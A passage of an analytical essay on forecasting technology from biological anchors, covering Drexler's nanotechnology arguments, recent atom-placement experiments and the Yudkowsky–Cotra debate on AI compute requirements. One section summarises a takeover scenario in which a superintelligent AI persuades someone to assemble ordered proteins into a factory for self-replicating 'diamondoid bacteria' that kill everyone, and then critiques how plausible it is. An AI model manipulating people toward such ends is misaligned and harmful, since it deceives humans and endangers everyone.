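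Flight may also be an unusually favourable example. A forecaster of fusion power could have picked temperature as the important quantity and the Sun as the anchor, but experimental reactors have run hotter than the Sun's core for decades without leading to a commercial power station. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests there are many ways to achieve it, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved once. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to study whether it is typical. Christiano's survey can't settle that, because it records how far each device lags behind its evolved counterpart, not how soon people built a useful one after reaching some biological milestone.

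These objections don't affect his argument against reasoning from the brain's efficiency, because that argument doesn't depend on the graph. A sceptic who points to a feature of the brain must also show that transformative AI needs that feature, and that developers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power.

Kokotajlo thinks learning from little data is one of the better candidates for a biological ability that machines would need to match. The case he sketches is that an AI that runs a company or leads an army can't practise for thousands of lifetimes, because the world would change and its mistakes would do serious damage. Researchers have also tried for decades to make machines learn as quickly as people, and on current trends larger networks would still fall short. He wasn't persuaded, and suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible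 case about the energy efficiency of birds. Later in 2021, a system called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games to above the average human score from about two hours of play on each, which weakens the claim that decades of failure would continue. However, running a company doesn't provide the constant feedback that Atari games do.

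## Nanotechnology and the argument from the cell

Forecasters have also used the cell as an anchor. In 1981 Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that because cells build complicated things molecule by molecule, people could design machines to do the same, and eventually do it better. He later called this molecular manufacturing, which means building products with machines that place molecules under programmed control. The cell shows that some molecular machinery works. Drexler used it to support two further claims, that engineered machinery could far outperform a cell's and that there is a practical way to make it.

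### From proteins to diamond

Drexler developed the argument in *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) and a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). It has four premises:

1. Cells build things with programmed molecular machines.
2. Evolution has had to make those machines from soft materials that work in water.
3. Stiffer materials would allow faster, denser and more accurate machines.
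4. People can use soft machines to build stiff ones.

If all four are true, engineers can make molecular machines that exceed a cell's.

Hardly anyone disputes that cells contain molecular machines. The ribosome reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into proteins. It has more than 50 protein parts, which can assemble themselves in a test tube. Heat makes these molecules vibrate, but some cells still copy DNA with only about one error per 10^11 units because they check and correct their work. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* calls biology "an irrefutable proof of concept" for building complex systems from individually placed molecules.

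Drexler explains why evolution never went beyond proteins by comparing a cell to a factory that can't shut down while it replaces its equipment. Ribosomes make only proteins, and evolution works by small changes, so life had no chance to switch to another material. He points out that alloy steel is ten times stronger than bone and that copper wires transmit signals a million times faster than nerves.

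The practical route begins with designing new proteins. In 1981 chemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule this out. Drexler answered that natural selection only requires proteins to fold reliably, not predictably, and that an engineer can choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, the engineer would have 10^600 to choose from. Protein machines would then use solids such as diamond to build second-generation machines that could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures.

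### The cell and the machine in numbers

Open Philanthropy looked into the idea and listed the capabilities Drexler claims for it, including production systems that could double their capital stock in under 10^4 seconds (2.8 hours). It said it did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many proposed applications. The table compares several of the claims with their nearest living equivalents. The last row comes from Robert Freitas, who designs medical devices on Drexler's principles.

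| Quantity | Living system | Proposed machine | Machine compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to copy itself | 1,200 seconds (*E. coli*) | 1,000 seconds | About equal |
| Atoms put in place per second | 2×10^7 (*E. coli*) | 10^6 | 20 times slower |
| Cycles per second | 10^6 (a fast enzyme) | 10^9 | 1,000 times faster |
| Bits stored per cubic micron | 2×10^9 (DNA) | 8×10^9 | 4 times denser |
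| Operations per second per watt | 5×10^13 (brain) | 10^16 | 200 times better |
| Oxygen delivered per unit volume | 1 (red blood cell) | 236 | 236 times more |

The copying time comes from a passage of *Engines of Creation* that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reproduces. Drexler thought a replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms and allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in

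10^9 atoms ÷ 10^6 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

Drexler's replicator would copy itself in about the time the bacterium *E. coli* takes to divide under good conditions. But *E. coli* is much larger and has to put about 2.6×10^10 atoms in place, not counting water. It therefore places atoms about twenty times as fast as the replicator, with thousands of ribosomes working at once. JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium nearer the replicator's size that biologists stripped down to a minimal set of genes, takes about three hours to divide, eleven times as long as the replicator.

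A million operations per second is roughly the rate of a fast enzyme, and Drexler considered it slow for a stiff mechanical arm. The fastest rate at which an arm can swing back and forth depends on the speed of sound in the material and the arm's length:

frequency ≈ √(stiffness ÷ density) ÷ length

An arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could move about fifty million times as often. Diamond is some 300 times stiffer than a typical protein and 2.6 times denser, so a diamond part could move only about 11 times as often as a protein part of the same length. Most of the speed comes from small size, which a cell's parts already have.

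Stiffness does more for accuracy. Heat makes a part jitter by a typical distance of

jitter = √(kT ÷ k_s)

where kT is the thermal energy, about 4×10^-21 joules at room temperature, and k_s is the part's stiffness as a spring. At 10 newtons per metre, a plausible value for a diamond arm, the jitter is 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the distance between bonded atoms. The muscle protein myosin has a stiffness of about 0.002 newtons per metre, so it jitters by 1.4 nanometres, the length of about nine bonds. Myosin works anyway, because it binds to a matching site on another protein when it drifts close enough.

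The figure for computing per watt depends on the earlier estimates of the brain's FLOP/s. The table uses 10^15. If one instruction on Drexler's computer is worth one FLOP, the computer would be 20,000 times as efficient as a brain at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10^13) and twice as efficient at the high end (10^17).

A comparison with current technology can also go out of date. In 1986 Drexler imagined a computer made of molecular rods. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones but would have only a millionth as far to go, so the machine would be about ten times faster than the electronic computers of the day. Ordinary chips had become ten times faster by the mid-1990s. In a 1981 paper, he proposed that a cube 0.1 microns wide could hold a bit or perform a logic operation, which gives 10^15 elements per cubic centimetre. In 2024 Samsung described a flash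 memory chip that stores about 28 billion bits per square millimetre in roughly 280 layers. If the stack is about 12 microns thick, it holds 2×10^15 bits per cubic centimetre, not counting the silicon underneath. Chipmakers reached Drexler's density, at least for memory, by improving the bulk methods he wanted to avoid.

### An artificial red cell

Freitas's best-known design, published in 1998, is a diamond sphere one micron across that would carry oxygen in the blood. It would store the gas at 1,000 atmospheres and deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a red blood cell.

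At that pressure and body temperature, a cubic micron of oxygen contains about 1.3×10^10 molecules. A cubic micron of fully loaded red cell contains 1.2×10^7 oxygen molecules, about a thousandth as many. The advantage Freitas gives is smaller because pumps, a computer and other tanks take up much of the sphere.

An industrial cylinder of oxygen at 200 atmospheres holds about 400 times as much per unit volume as red cells, so it is unsurprising that a strong container can hold more oxygen than haemoglobin. The hard part is making a tank a micron wide, with pumps that can sort molecules in blood for months without clogging or provoking the immune system. We can't tell from the figure of 236 whether anyone can do that. The same is true of Freitas's later design in *Microbivores*, a mechanical white cell that would clear bacteria from the bloodstream.

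### Heat, water and weak bonds

The physicist Richard Jones, author of the 2004 book *Soft Machines*, accepts the existence proof and, in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, calls it Drexler's most compelling argument. But he rejects the inference that a cell's soft materials are a handicap. In *The slow road to digital matter* he explains that physics works differently in a cell than in ordinary machinery. Water molecules constantly knock parts about, surfaces stick together strongly, and viscosity is so great that inertia hardly matters. Cells use these conditions in ways that have no counterpart in a gearbox. Their parts find each other by drifting, fit together by sticking, and do work by changing shape.

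Drexler's answer is to run the machinery in a vacuum, where there is no viscosity and stray molecules can't get in the way. That is a good answer for a sealed factory, but a robot in the bloodstream would still have to deal with water, at least on its outside. Jones also has objections that apply in a vacuum. In a 2005 list of six challenges, he asked whether small pieces of diamond would keep their intended shape, since surface atoms tend to rearrange themselves, and how a factory could bring in raw materials without letting in contaminants. He thinks researchers have made little progress on these challenges since then.

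Yudkowsky has argued that there must be a level of molecular machinery far above biology, because proteins are held in shape by weak forces between molecules, whereas diamond is held together by strong covalent bonds. Critics replied that he had the chemistry wrong, since the chain of every protein is also covalently bonded.

In a 1988 note on his earlier paper, Drexler reports that alpha-4, a protein chemists had designed from scratch, has a stability of 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. Breaking a single carbon–carbon bond takes about 83 kilocalories per mole. Natural proteins were therefore not as stable as proteins can be, and chemists made a more stable one while still relying on weak bonds.

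Stiffer machines wouldn't necessarily do a protein's job better. Many enzymes have to flex to work, and a cell has to be able to take its proteins apart. Some enzymes already react with molecules about as fast as the molecules can diffuse to them. The weak bonds that hold proteins in shape are good evidence that engineers can beat biology on strength and heat resistance, but poor evidence that they can beat it on speed or efficiency in water.

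### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, disputed the step from soft machines to stiff ones. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to hold every atom near the reaction site. He said its fingers would be too fat to fit there, since they would also be made of atoms, and too sticky to release what they held.

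Drexler and several colleagues replied that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without such fingers, and that an assembler would likewise hold one reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against the right place. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that enzymes need water, and that a machine that works in water can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley said this left Drexler in "a pretend world" where atoms go wherever a program directs them.

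Smalley was right that enzymes don't show what chemistry a dry machine could do. But his claim about fingers was too strong, as the experiments below show. His motives were partly political. The encyclopedia entry *Molecular assembler* reports that he believed Drexler's warnings about runaway replicators would threaten public support for nanotechnology.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question at the request of Congress. It accepted that people could calculate how well such systems might perform, but said nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or efficiencies they would actually achieve. It also said nobody could predict which line of research might lead to systems that greatly exceed biological ones. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Its criticism applies fairly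 to the numbers in the table above, which assume a working machine.

### Forecasts of a date

*Engines of Creation* says the developments it describes "will sweep the world within ten to fifty years". In 1993, according to Elon University's database of predictions, Drexler told *Wired* that trends in miniaturisation pointed to remarkable results around 2015. His 1981 paper predicts no date, and his 1991 book with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit answers the question of when the technology will arrive with "No one knows." *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) says that Drexler "never offered a simple countdown", which is true of the 1981 paper and the 1991 book but not of his other two predictions.

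Some forecasts came from people doing the laboratory work. Drexler quotes William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech, who thought that designing enzymes from scratch might take less than ten or fifteen years. Computer-designed enzymes that biochemists widely accepted arrived in 2008, over twenty years later. In the 1991 book's chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* (Foresight Institute), William DeGrado, a chemist who helped design alpha-4, expects to be able "to think about designing molecular devices" within five to ten years. His wording is too vague to score, but designed proteins that work as switches became common only in the late 2010s.

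The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has since asked whether the technology always appears to be about 20 years away. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He has disowned much of what he wrote in that period.

| Forecast | What it was about | Result by December 2026 |
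|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1981: people can design proteins before they can predict natural folds | Ability to make | Right: alpha-4 came in the 1980s, accurate prediction around 2020 |
| Drexler, 1986: assemblers and nanotechnology within 10 to 50 years | Ability to make | Not yet; the range ends in 2036 |
| Drexler, 1992: components with a tensile strength above 50 gigapascals | Finished device | Right for small samples |
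| Drexler, 1993: a million supercomputers in a pocket around 2015 | Both | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: war with nanotechnology before 2015 | Ability to make | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005: full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Ability to make | Wrong |

The 1993 forecast missed by a wide margin. The fastest supercomputer at the end of that year performed about 1.2×10^11 FLOP/s, so a million of them would perform 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s. The fastest in 2015 performed 3.4×10^16 FLOP/s and filled a large hall.

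The forecasts about finished devices are mostly untested, because nobody has built the devices. Tensile strength is an exception. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University measured a strength of over 80 gigapascals in bundles of carbon nanotubes a few centimetres long, which they had grown from hot gas without any molecular machinery. Physicists could already calculate a material's strength from its bonds in 1992. But Drexler had no way to calculate from a cell when people would learn to make the material, because that depends on how many problems they meet along the way.

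### Placing atoms with a probe

Drexler's idea of pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen spot now works for a few kinds of atoms. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp probe over a surface and measures the tiny current between them. It can also push atoms around, but researchers usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the probe's tip are arranged. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, dealt with this problem by swapping the roles of the probe and the sample. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes the method. Molecules that stand upright on the sample act as the tools, and the building happens on a flat silicon chip on the probe. Chemists made the molecules, so they know each tool's structure.

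Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), including Freitas and Merkle, report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that the company used this method to build with carbon. The researchers remove hydrogen from two spots on the chip, line up a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms, switch off the voltage and bring the tool and chip together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. When they separate them, the pair stays on the chip. They did this nine times, with a new tool each time, to make an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four.

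This answers the claim that a tool can't let go of an atom. The tool holds the carbon with a bond, not fingers, and releases it because that bond breaks while the carbon's bond to the chip stays intact.

The process is still far from manufacturing. The team placed a single pair successfully in 184 of 197 attempts. The success rates for four successive steps were 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of completing all four without a mistake is

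0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70

That is for eight atoms, whereas Drexler's billion-atom replicator would take 5×10^8 steps at two atoms each. To have an even chance of finishing without error correction, the process could make no more than about one mistake in 10^9 steps, an error rate tens of millions of times lower than the current one. Even at one step per second, much faster than the experiment's repeated approaches and scans allow, the job would take 16 years instead of 1,000 seconds. The apparatus also works at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero.

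The team can improve a tool quickly once it knows what to change. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, where the same tool sometimes added carbon and sometimes removed a silicon atom. They got the outcome they wanted only 40 to 60% of the time, which limited them to about five operations in a row. They then redesigned the tool, replacing its germanium atom with a carbon atom and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin, though its true failure rate could still be about 2%.

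The same experiments support one of Jones's worries. When the researchers removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps moved and formed a new pair by themselves. A designer who wants a particular shape has to allow for such rearrangements.

Software may speed up this kind of work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

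### The route that advanced

Building with DNA and proteins has advanced much further than building with diamond. The chemist Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers choose DNA sequences that fold themselves into planned shapes. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long and turned it with electric fields in milliseconds, at least 100,000 times faster than earlier DNA machines. Trillions of such structures can form at once in a test tube, whereas the probe builds one at a time.

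Protein design has progressed even further. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and researchers now use AI to design proteins that bind to chosen targets or speed up chosen reactions. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a designed protein particle. Jones also cites the fatty particles that carry the messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech vaccines. These particles assemble themselves and respond to their surroundings, as the parts of a cell do.

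In his 1981 paper, Drexler correctly predicted that this route would start with protein design. He had a good reason for thinking protein design was easier than it looked, but it came from comparing an engineer's freedom with natural selection's, not from measurements of speed, density or strength. Those measurements all favoured diamond, the material people have had the most trouble building with. Nobody has used designed proteins to build a second generation of stiff machines, and the scanning-probe researchers skipped the protein stage.

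In *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page of notes revised in July 2026, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that molecular technology keeps improving but has turned out wet, random and chemical. Even people Drexler inspired ended up working this way, and Shalizi doubts that they were too stupid or conservative to follow the original plan. Some of Drexler's supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment for the slow progress. Jones answers that American quarrels didn't bind anyone else, and asks why China hasn't developed the technology by now if it's easy. Jones seems right, although a lack of money probably slowed the experiments. CBN's recent results came after the Canadian government and a banknote printer paid for a large team.

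### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky revived the argument from the cell in his warnings about AI. A scenario he published in 2022 follows Drexler's path of 1981 but leaves out the decades of research. In it, a superintelligent AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a small factory. The factory builds what he called "diamondoid bacteria", which replicate using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

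The computational physicist titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined whether this was plausible, with help from Philip Moriarty, who had tried to build diamond with scanning probes. titotal found that "diamondoid bacteria" was not a scientific term and traced its first appearance online to a September 2021 tweet. Research on building diamond structures atom by atom had produced many simulations but no diamond, and had largely stalled. titotal doubted that even a very capable AI could invent the technology quickly, because the work requires a long series of difficult experiments.

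One commenter called the critique a non sequitur because its evidence did little to settle the actual disagreement. On this view, slow progress by human researchers doesn't limit a far more intelligent system. Defenders of Yudkowsky add that the scenario is only meant as a minimum for what such a system could do, so refuting one weapon would leave others. titotal replied that the post never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole, and that the state of the research is obviously relevant to whether this weapon is feasible.

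Both sides have a point, but the scenario can serve as a minimum only if it would work. *Grey goo is unlikely* gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the pace of research. Replicators outside a factory have to find their own materials, and a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine made mostly of carbon would avoid that shortage, but it would still have to turn air into diamond using only the sunlight that falls on something the size of a bacterium.

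CBN's experiments have since weakened titotal's claim that the field had stalled. They also give a small example of how much an intelligent designer could work out without a laboratory. According to Cowie and colleagues, the bond that has to break and the bond that has to hold differ in strength by only about 1%, so their calculated strengths didn't clearly show which would break. More detailed simulations reproduced the successful transfer, but the team needed hundreds of trials to measure how often it fails, and couldn't identify a cause for 11 of the failures.

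## Whether the requirement is a fixed number

All of these anchors treat the requirement as a number that better measurement would pin down. Yudkowsky's main objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is that there is no such number, because the compute needed to build a mind depends on what the builders know. Set out in full, the three-factor argument introduced earlier has five steps:

1. Human-level AI arrives when the compute available reaches the compute required.
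2. The compute required falls as people learn more about cognition and algorithms.
3. Nobody can graph how fast that knowledge grows, or how much compute is required at each level of it.
4. A brain supplies at most one data point, for a design that evolution found by methods very unlike ours.
5. So no date follows, however carefully we measure the brain or project the price of chips.

Let C(t) be the compute available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the compute required by people who know K. The date is then the first year in which

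C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec had a graph of C. Yudkowsky compares relying on it to looking for your keys under the streetlight because you can see better there.

### From ignorance to competence

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Cotra's model includes the second. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* considers the extreme case of the second step, in which a programmer with unlimited computing power could play perfect Go by checking every possible game, or run AIXI, a theoretical design that would then perform superbly. On this view, working out how to build AI means reducing the computing power needed to do what is already possible in principle.

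Yudkowsky imagines giving the researchers of 1960 a computer of unlimited power. They knew so little that their quickest way to produce a mind might have been a vast tournament among random programs, requiring about 10^43 operations. Researchers now have gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter of a network in the direction that reduces its errors. Each trial therefore yields much more information than in a tournament, which shows only which programs did better. Yudkowsky estimates that knowledge of gradient descent lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, and that further knowledge will move it towards the number of operations needed to run a single brain.

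| What the builders know | Their cheapest route | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| How to recognise success | Rerun evolution | 10^43 |
| Gradient descent | Train a network the size of a brain | about 10^33 |
| How a newborn's brain works and learns | Run one for 32 years | 10^24 |
| Everything in a textbook from the future | Run a 1995 home computer for a year | about 3×10^15 |

The third row uses Cotra's lifetime figure, and the last assumes 10^8 operations per second. The last row is speculation, because nobody can show that a 1995 computer would be enough. The textbook is Yudkowsky's favourite anchor. He expects a fully competent builder to need less computation than a brain uses, since chips work faster and more exactly than neurons. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain if AI arrives in the next few decades. But LLaMa-3.1-405B holds a conversation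 on about a hundredth of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, so savings of that size are possible for some of what a brain does.

The fourth step of the argument is also sound. A working brain shows that people who knew everything about how it works would need no more compute than the brain uses. That sets an upper limit on the bottom end of the curve, but it can't be used to work out how far along the curve today's researchers are.

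### What would connect a brain to a machine

Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicts AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about what a brain uses. We know how neurons and transistors use energy, and can see that the amounts they use have little to do with each other. He thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains and future AIs use it, and that this ignorance doesn't make the comparison informative.

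We can use the brain's computation to estimate a machine's requirement only if something influences both. The obvious candidate is the task itself. Suppose general intelligence takes some minimum amount of computing, and evolution and engineers each use between one and a thousand times that minimum. We could then measure the brain and estimate the machine's requirement to within a factor of a thousand either way. If each could exceed the minimum by twenty orders of magnitude, for unrelated reasons, we would learn almost nothing about the machine from measuring the brain.

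Yudkowsky expects the reasons for a machine's resource use to be unrelated to the reasons for biology's. Evolution makes blind changes to genomes and keeps whatever reproduces. Engineers think about the problem, invent new designs and look for the one that works with the fewest resources. They have no reason to stay with a method whose resource use happens to resemble nature's.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answers that he would take watts seriously too if machines got systematically better as they put more power to use and no better measure were available. Machines would also have to start showing insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as their power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks computation meets these conditions.

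This is a good reply because it rests on an observed relationship rather than a resemblance, but it supports only a loose link. In the comparison of bees with an image classifier, the two differed by a factor of a thousand on a similar task.

Alexander illustrates a forecast without this link by imagining a scientist in 1858 who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Ships are about 200 metres long and double in length every 18 years. They need to become 1,750 times longer (the scientist's figure for the Moon is ten times too small), which takes 10.8 doublings. The scientist therefore predicts spaceflight in 2052, which is also the median date in Cotra's report. The scientist has a natural target and a steady trend, but making a ship longer doesn't help it reach space. Cotra's forecast is better supported because giving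 a neural network more compute usually does make it better.

### An upper limit on the date

Karnofsky's defence of the method as a limit starts from the one expensive route to transformative AI that Cotra describes, training an enormous network by brute force. If that route would work, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. If the route requires B, then R(K) is at most B for anyone who knows how to follow it, and the date is no later than the year C reaches B. The limit is soft because B is uncertain and the route might fail.

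This argument doesn't require AI to be developed the way Cotra describes, and Karnofsky thinks it almost certainly won't be. He expects narrow systems to earn money, attract investment and data, and gradually take on broader work, without a single giant training run. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, when he expected even a rerun of evolution to be affordable. These figures are partly judgement calls. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't happened by 2060, which he would normally translate into 60 to 65%, but he lowered the figure because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

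Yudkowsky replied in the dialogue that the compute-heavy route may not work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. In that case, B isn't a limit on anything. Later evidence counts against this reply. Grok 4's training took over a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3's, and models kept improving throughout that range. Developers also changed the design and the training, so they haven't tested exactly what Yudkowsky described, but Karnofsky's argument only requires that something fairly close to it work.

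In the dialogue, Yudkowsky says Cotra's date is predictably too late, which would make it an upper limit of the kind he rejects. He has his imaginary opponent point this out, admits "there's some justice to that", and splits his claim into two. The first is that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and the second is that his own view of AI implies an earlier date than Cotra's. He gave the same answer more bluntly in a discussion of Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*: "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false".

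A better objection is that a correct limit can still provide very little information. If you had given a 5% chance to AI arriving after 2100, then learning for certain that it will arrive by 2100 would multiply the probability of every earlier year by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which hardly changes the forecast. If you had given later dates an 80% chance, the multiplier would be five. Karnofsky accepts this, saying that he wrote for people who assumed transformative AI was nowhere close and that the method gives no reason to change your mind if you expect AI soon on other grounds.

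It also did little to limit how early he should expect AI. In 2021 he had trouble seeing how anyone could put the chance of AI by 2036 above 50%, but in the 2025 discussion he puts it above 50% by about 2031.

Cotra offered her result as a central estimate, not purely as a limit. She recognised that leaving out routes that need less compute made her dates too late, but thought other omissions made them too early, especially in the near term, when a shortage of data or testing could hold up a project that had enough compute. She judged that these errors roughly cancelled out. Karnofsky's defence therefore supports his own use of her model better than it supports her median of about 2050.

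### Computing power and the pace of research

Moravec held that computing power sets the pace of AI research. If so, knowledge doesn't advance independently of hardware. In the 1998 paper that Hanson reviewed, Moravec supported his view by arguing that AI had stalled for thirty years. The field's pioneers had 1 MIPS machines in 1960, and a typical AI workstation in 1990 was no faster.

Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, firing most researchers to buy faster machines for the rest should speed up the field, a possibility that Moravec's toy model explored. If it depended on the fastest computer any researcher could use, Moravec had to show that the power of the fastest computers had not grown either. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used much more powerful parallel machines before 1990.

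Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while the ordinary workstation on his desk delivered 20. So AI researchers had less usable computing power than a list of their equipment would suggest. This explains why the field might have been short of computing power, but it doesn't show that more would have produced the missing ideas.

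Moravec thought that researchers in the fields that felt short of knowledge had made "a giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said the unconscious part needed trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help supply those terabytes. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power.

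Hanson wanted a production function, an equation giving the rate of successful experiments for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. With that equation and the number of successes needed, one could calculate the best time to buy computers or hire people. Neither Hanson nor Moravec had such an equation, so they could not settle whether Moravec's curve of computing power also described the growth of knowledge.

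### Measuring part of the curve

Modern training gives Moravec a better answer to Hanson's question about the terabytes. A language model acquires facts and skills by processing text, so developers don't have to write them in. Because training uses compute to produce software, a larger budget may now be enough for a project that once needed more knowledge from its programmers.

Yudkowsky points out that the team that won the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Training one much larger model would not have helped, because nobody at the time had a standard way to turn a lot more compute into a better result.

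Researchers can now measure two parts of R. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as developers use more compute with one method. Studies of algorithmic progress measure how the compute needed to reach a fixed standard falls as methods improve. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra used a slower rate, one halving every two to three years, because she expected progress to be harder on a problem less familiar than image recognition.

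These measurements weaken the third step of Yudkowsky's argument. But while a scaling law predicts how often a model will be wrong about the next word, it doesn't predict how accurate the model must be to transform an economy. Cotra used the brain to estimate that. Her forecast therefore combines a measured trend with a guess about how far along it a model must get, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the guess.

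In comments on the dialogue, Carl Shulman defended giving compute the most attention, arguing that it has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a constant number of researchers would keep lowering the requirement, because their discoveries add up.

Yudkowsky proposed a test of whether algorithmic progress is as smooth as Cotra assumed. At her rate, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He clearly thinks they could not have. Cotra replied that a good team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with "significantly more compute". Her definition of the requirement makes this reply easier to defend, because it gives an imaginary team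 a few years to develop its methods instead of having it run an old program unchanged on a bigger computer.

Paul Christiano compared a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that year using about a fiftieth of the compute. Modern hardware would have given it an advantage of well over a thousandfold. A factor of 50 over twenty years means that the requirement halved every 3.5 years, which is slower than Cotra assumed. But Christiano also found that the old software basically couldn't play as well as the programs of 2015, however much extra compute it had.

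Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested as an explanation that each algorithm improves with more compute up to a point, after which extra compute helps very little. In his view, old and new methods perform about equally well at low levels of compute, and the main advantage of the new ones is that they keep improving up to higher levels.

If that is right, the size of algorithmic progress depends on the standard used to measure it. Progress looks modest and steady at a level of performance the old method could reach, and unlimited at a level it couldn't. A forecaster of transformative AI cares about a level that no existing method has reached, so the second case is the relevant one. This is a serious problem for extending a trend like Hernandez and Brown's to abilities machines don't yet have.

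### A slope or a cliff

The evidence would favor Cotra's side if the compute needed for many different abilities kept falling at similar, steady rates, even in years when researchers introduced new methods. It would favor that side more strongly if someone used those rates to predict how much compute a new ability would need before any machine had it. R would then be a curve that forecasters could extend, and they could calculate how many years an error in the biological anchor would shift the forecast date.

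Yudkowsky's view would gain support if a new method suddenly produced an ability with a thousandth of the compute that older methods need, or produced one that older methods could not, however much compute they used. If the compute needed halves every two and a half years, a thousandfold saving should take 25 years. If that saving came all at once, a forecast based on the steady rate would be badly wrong, and a more accurate count of synapses would not have corrected it.

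In the dialogue, he gives mixture-of-experts models as an example of a technique that could upset Cotra's calculation, although he didn't expect it to go anywhere. It has since become common, and Kimi K3 uses only one twenty-seventh of its parameters for each token. The true saving is probably smaller, since a model of the same size that used all its parameters would presumably perform better. Cotra's rate implies a saving of about fourfold from all improvements combined over the same five years, so this technique alone could have beaten her trend, but it saved far less than a thousandfold.

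## How the dated forecasts turned out

Each forecast combines a prediction about hardware with a date for what the machine will be able to do, and either can be wrong when the other is right. Turing, for example, was right about storage, but his date for ability was about 25 years too early. The table shows how four later forecasts did on both parts. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast human-level AI, while Cotra forecast transformative AI.

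| Forecast | Hardware | Result | Date for AI | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Right, and early | About 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10^14 for $1,000 before 2030 | Right on speed, wrong on memory | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 for $1,000 by about 2019 | Wrong by a factor of about 200 | 2029 | Open |
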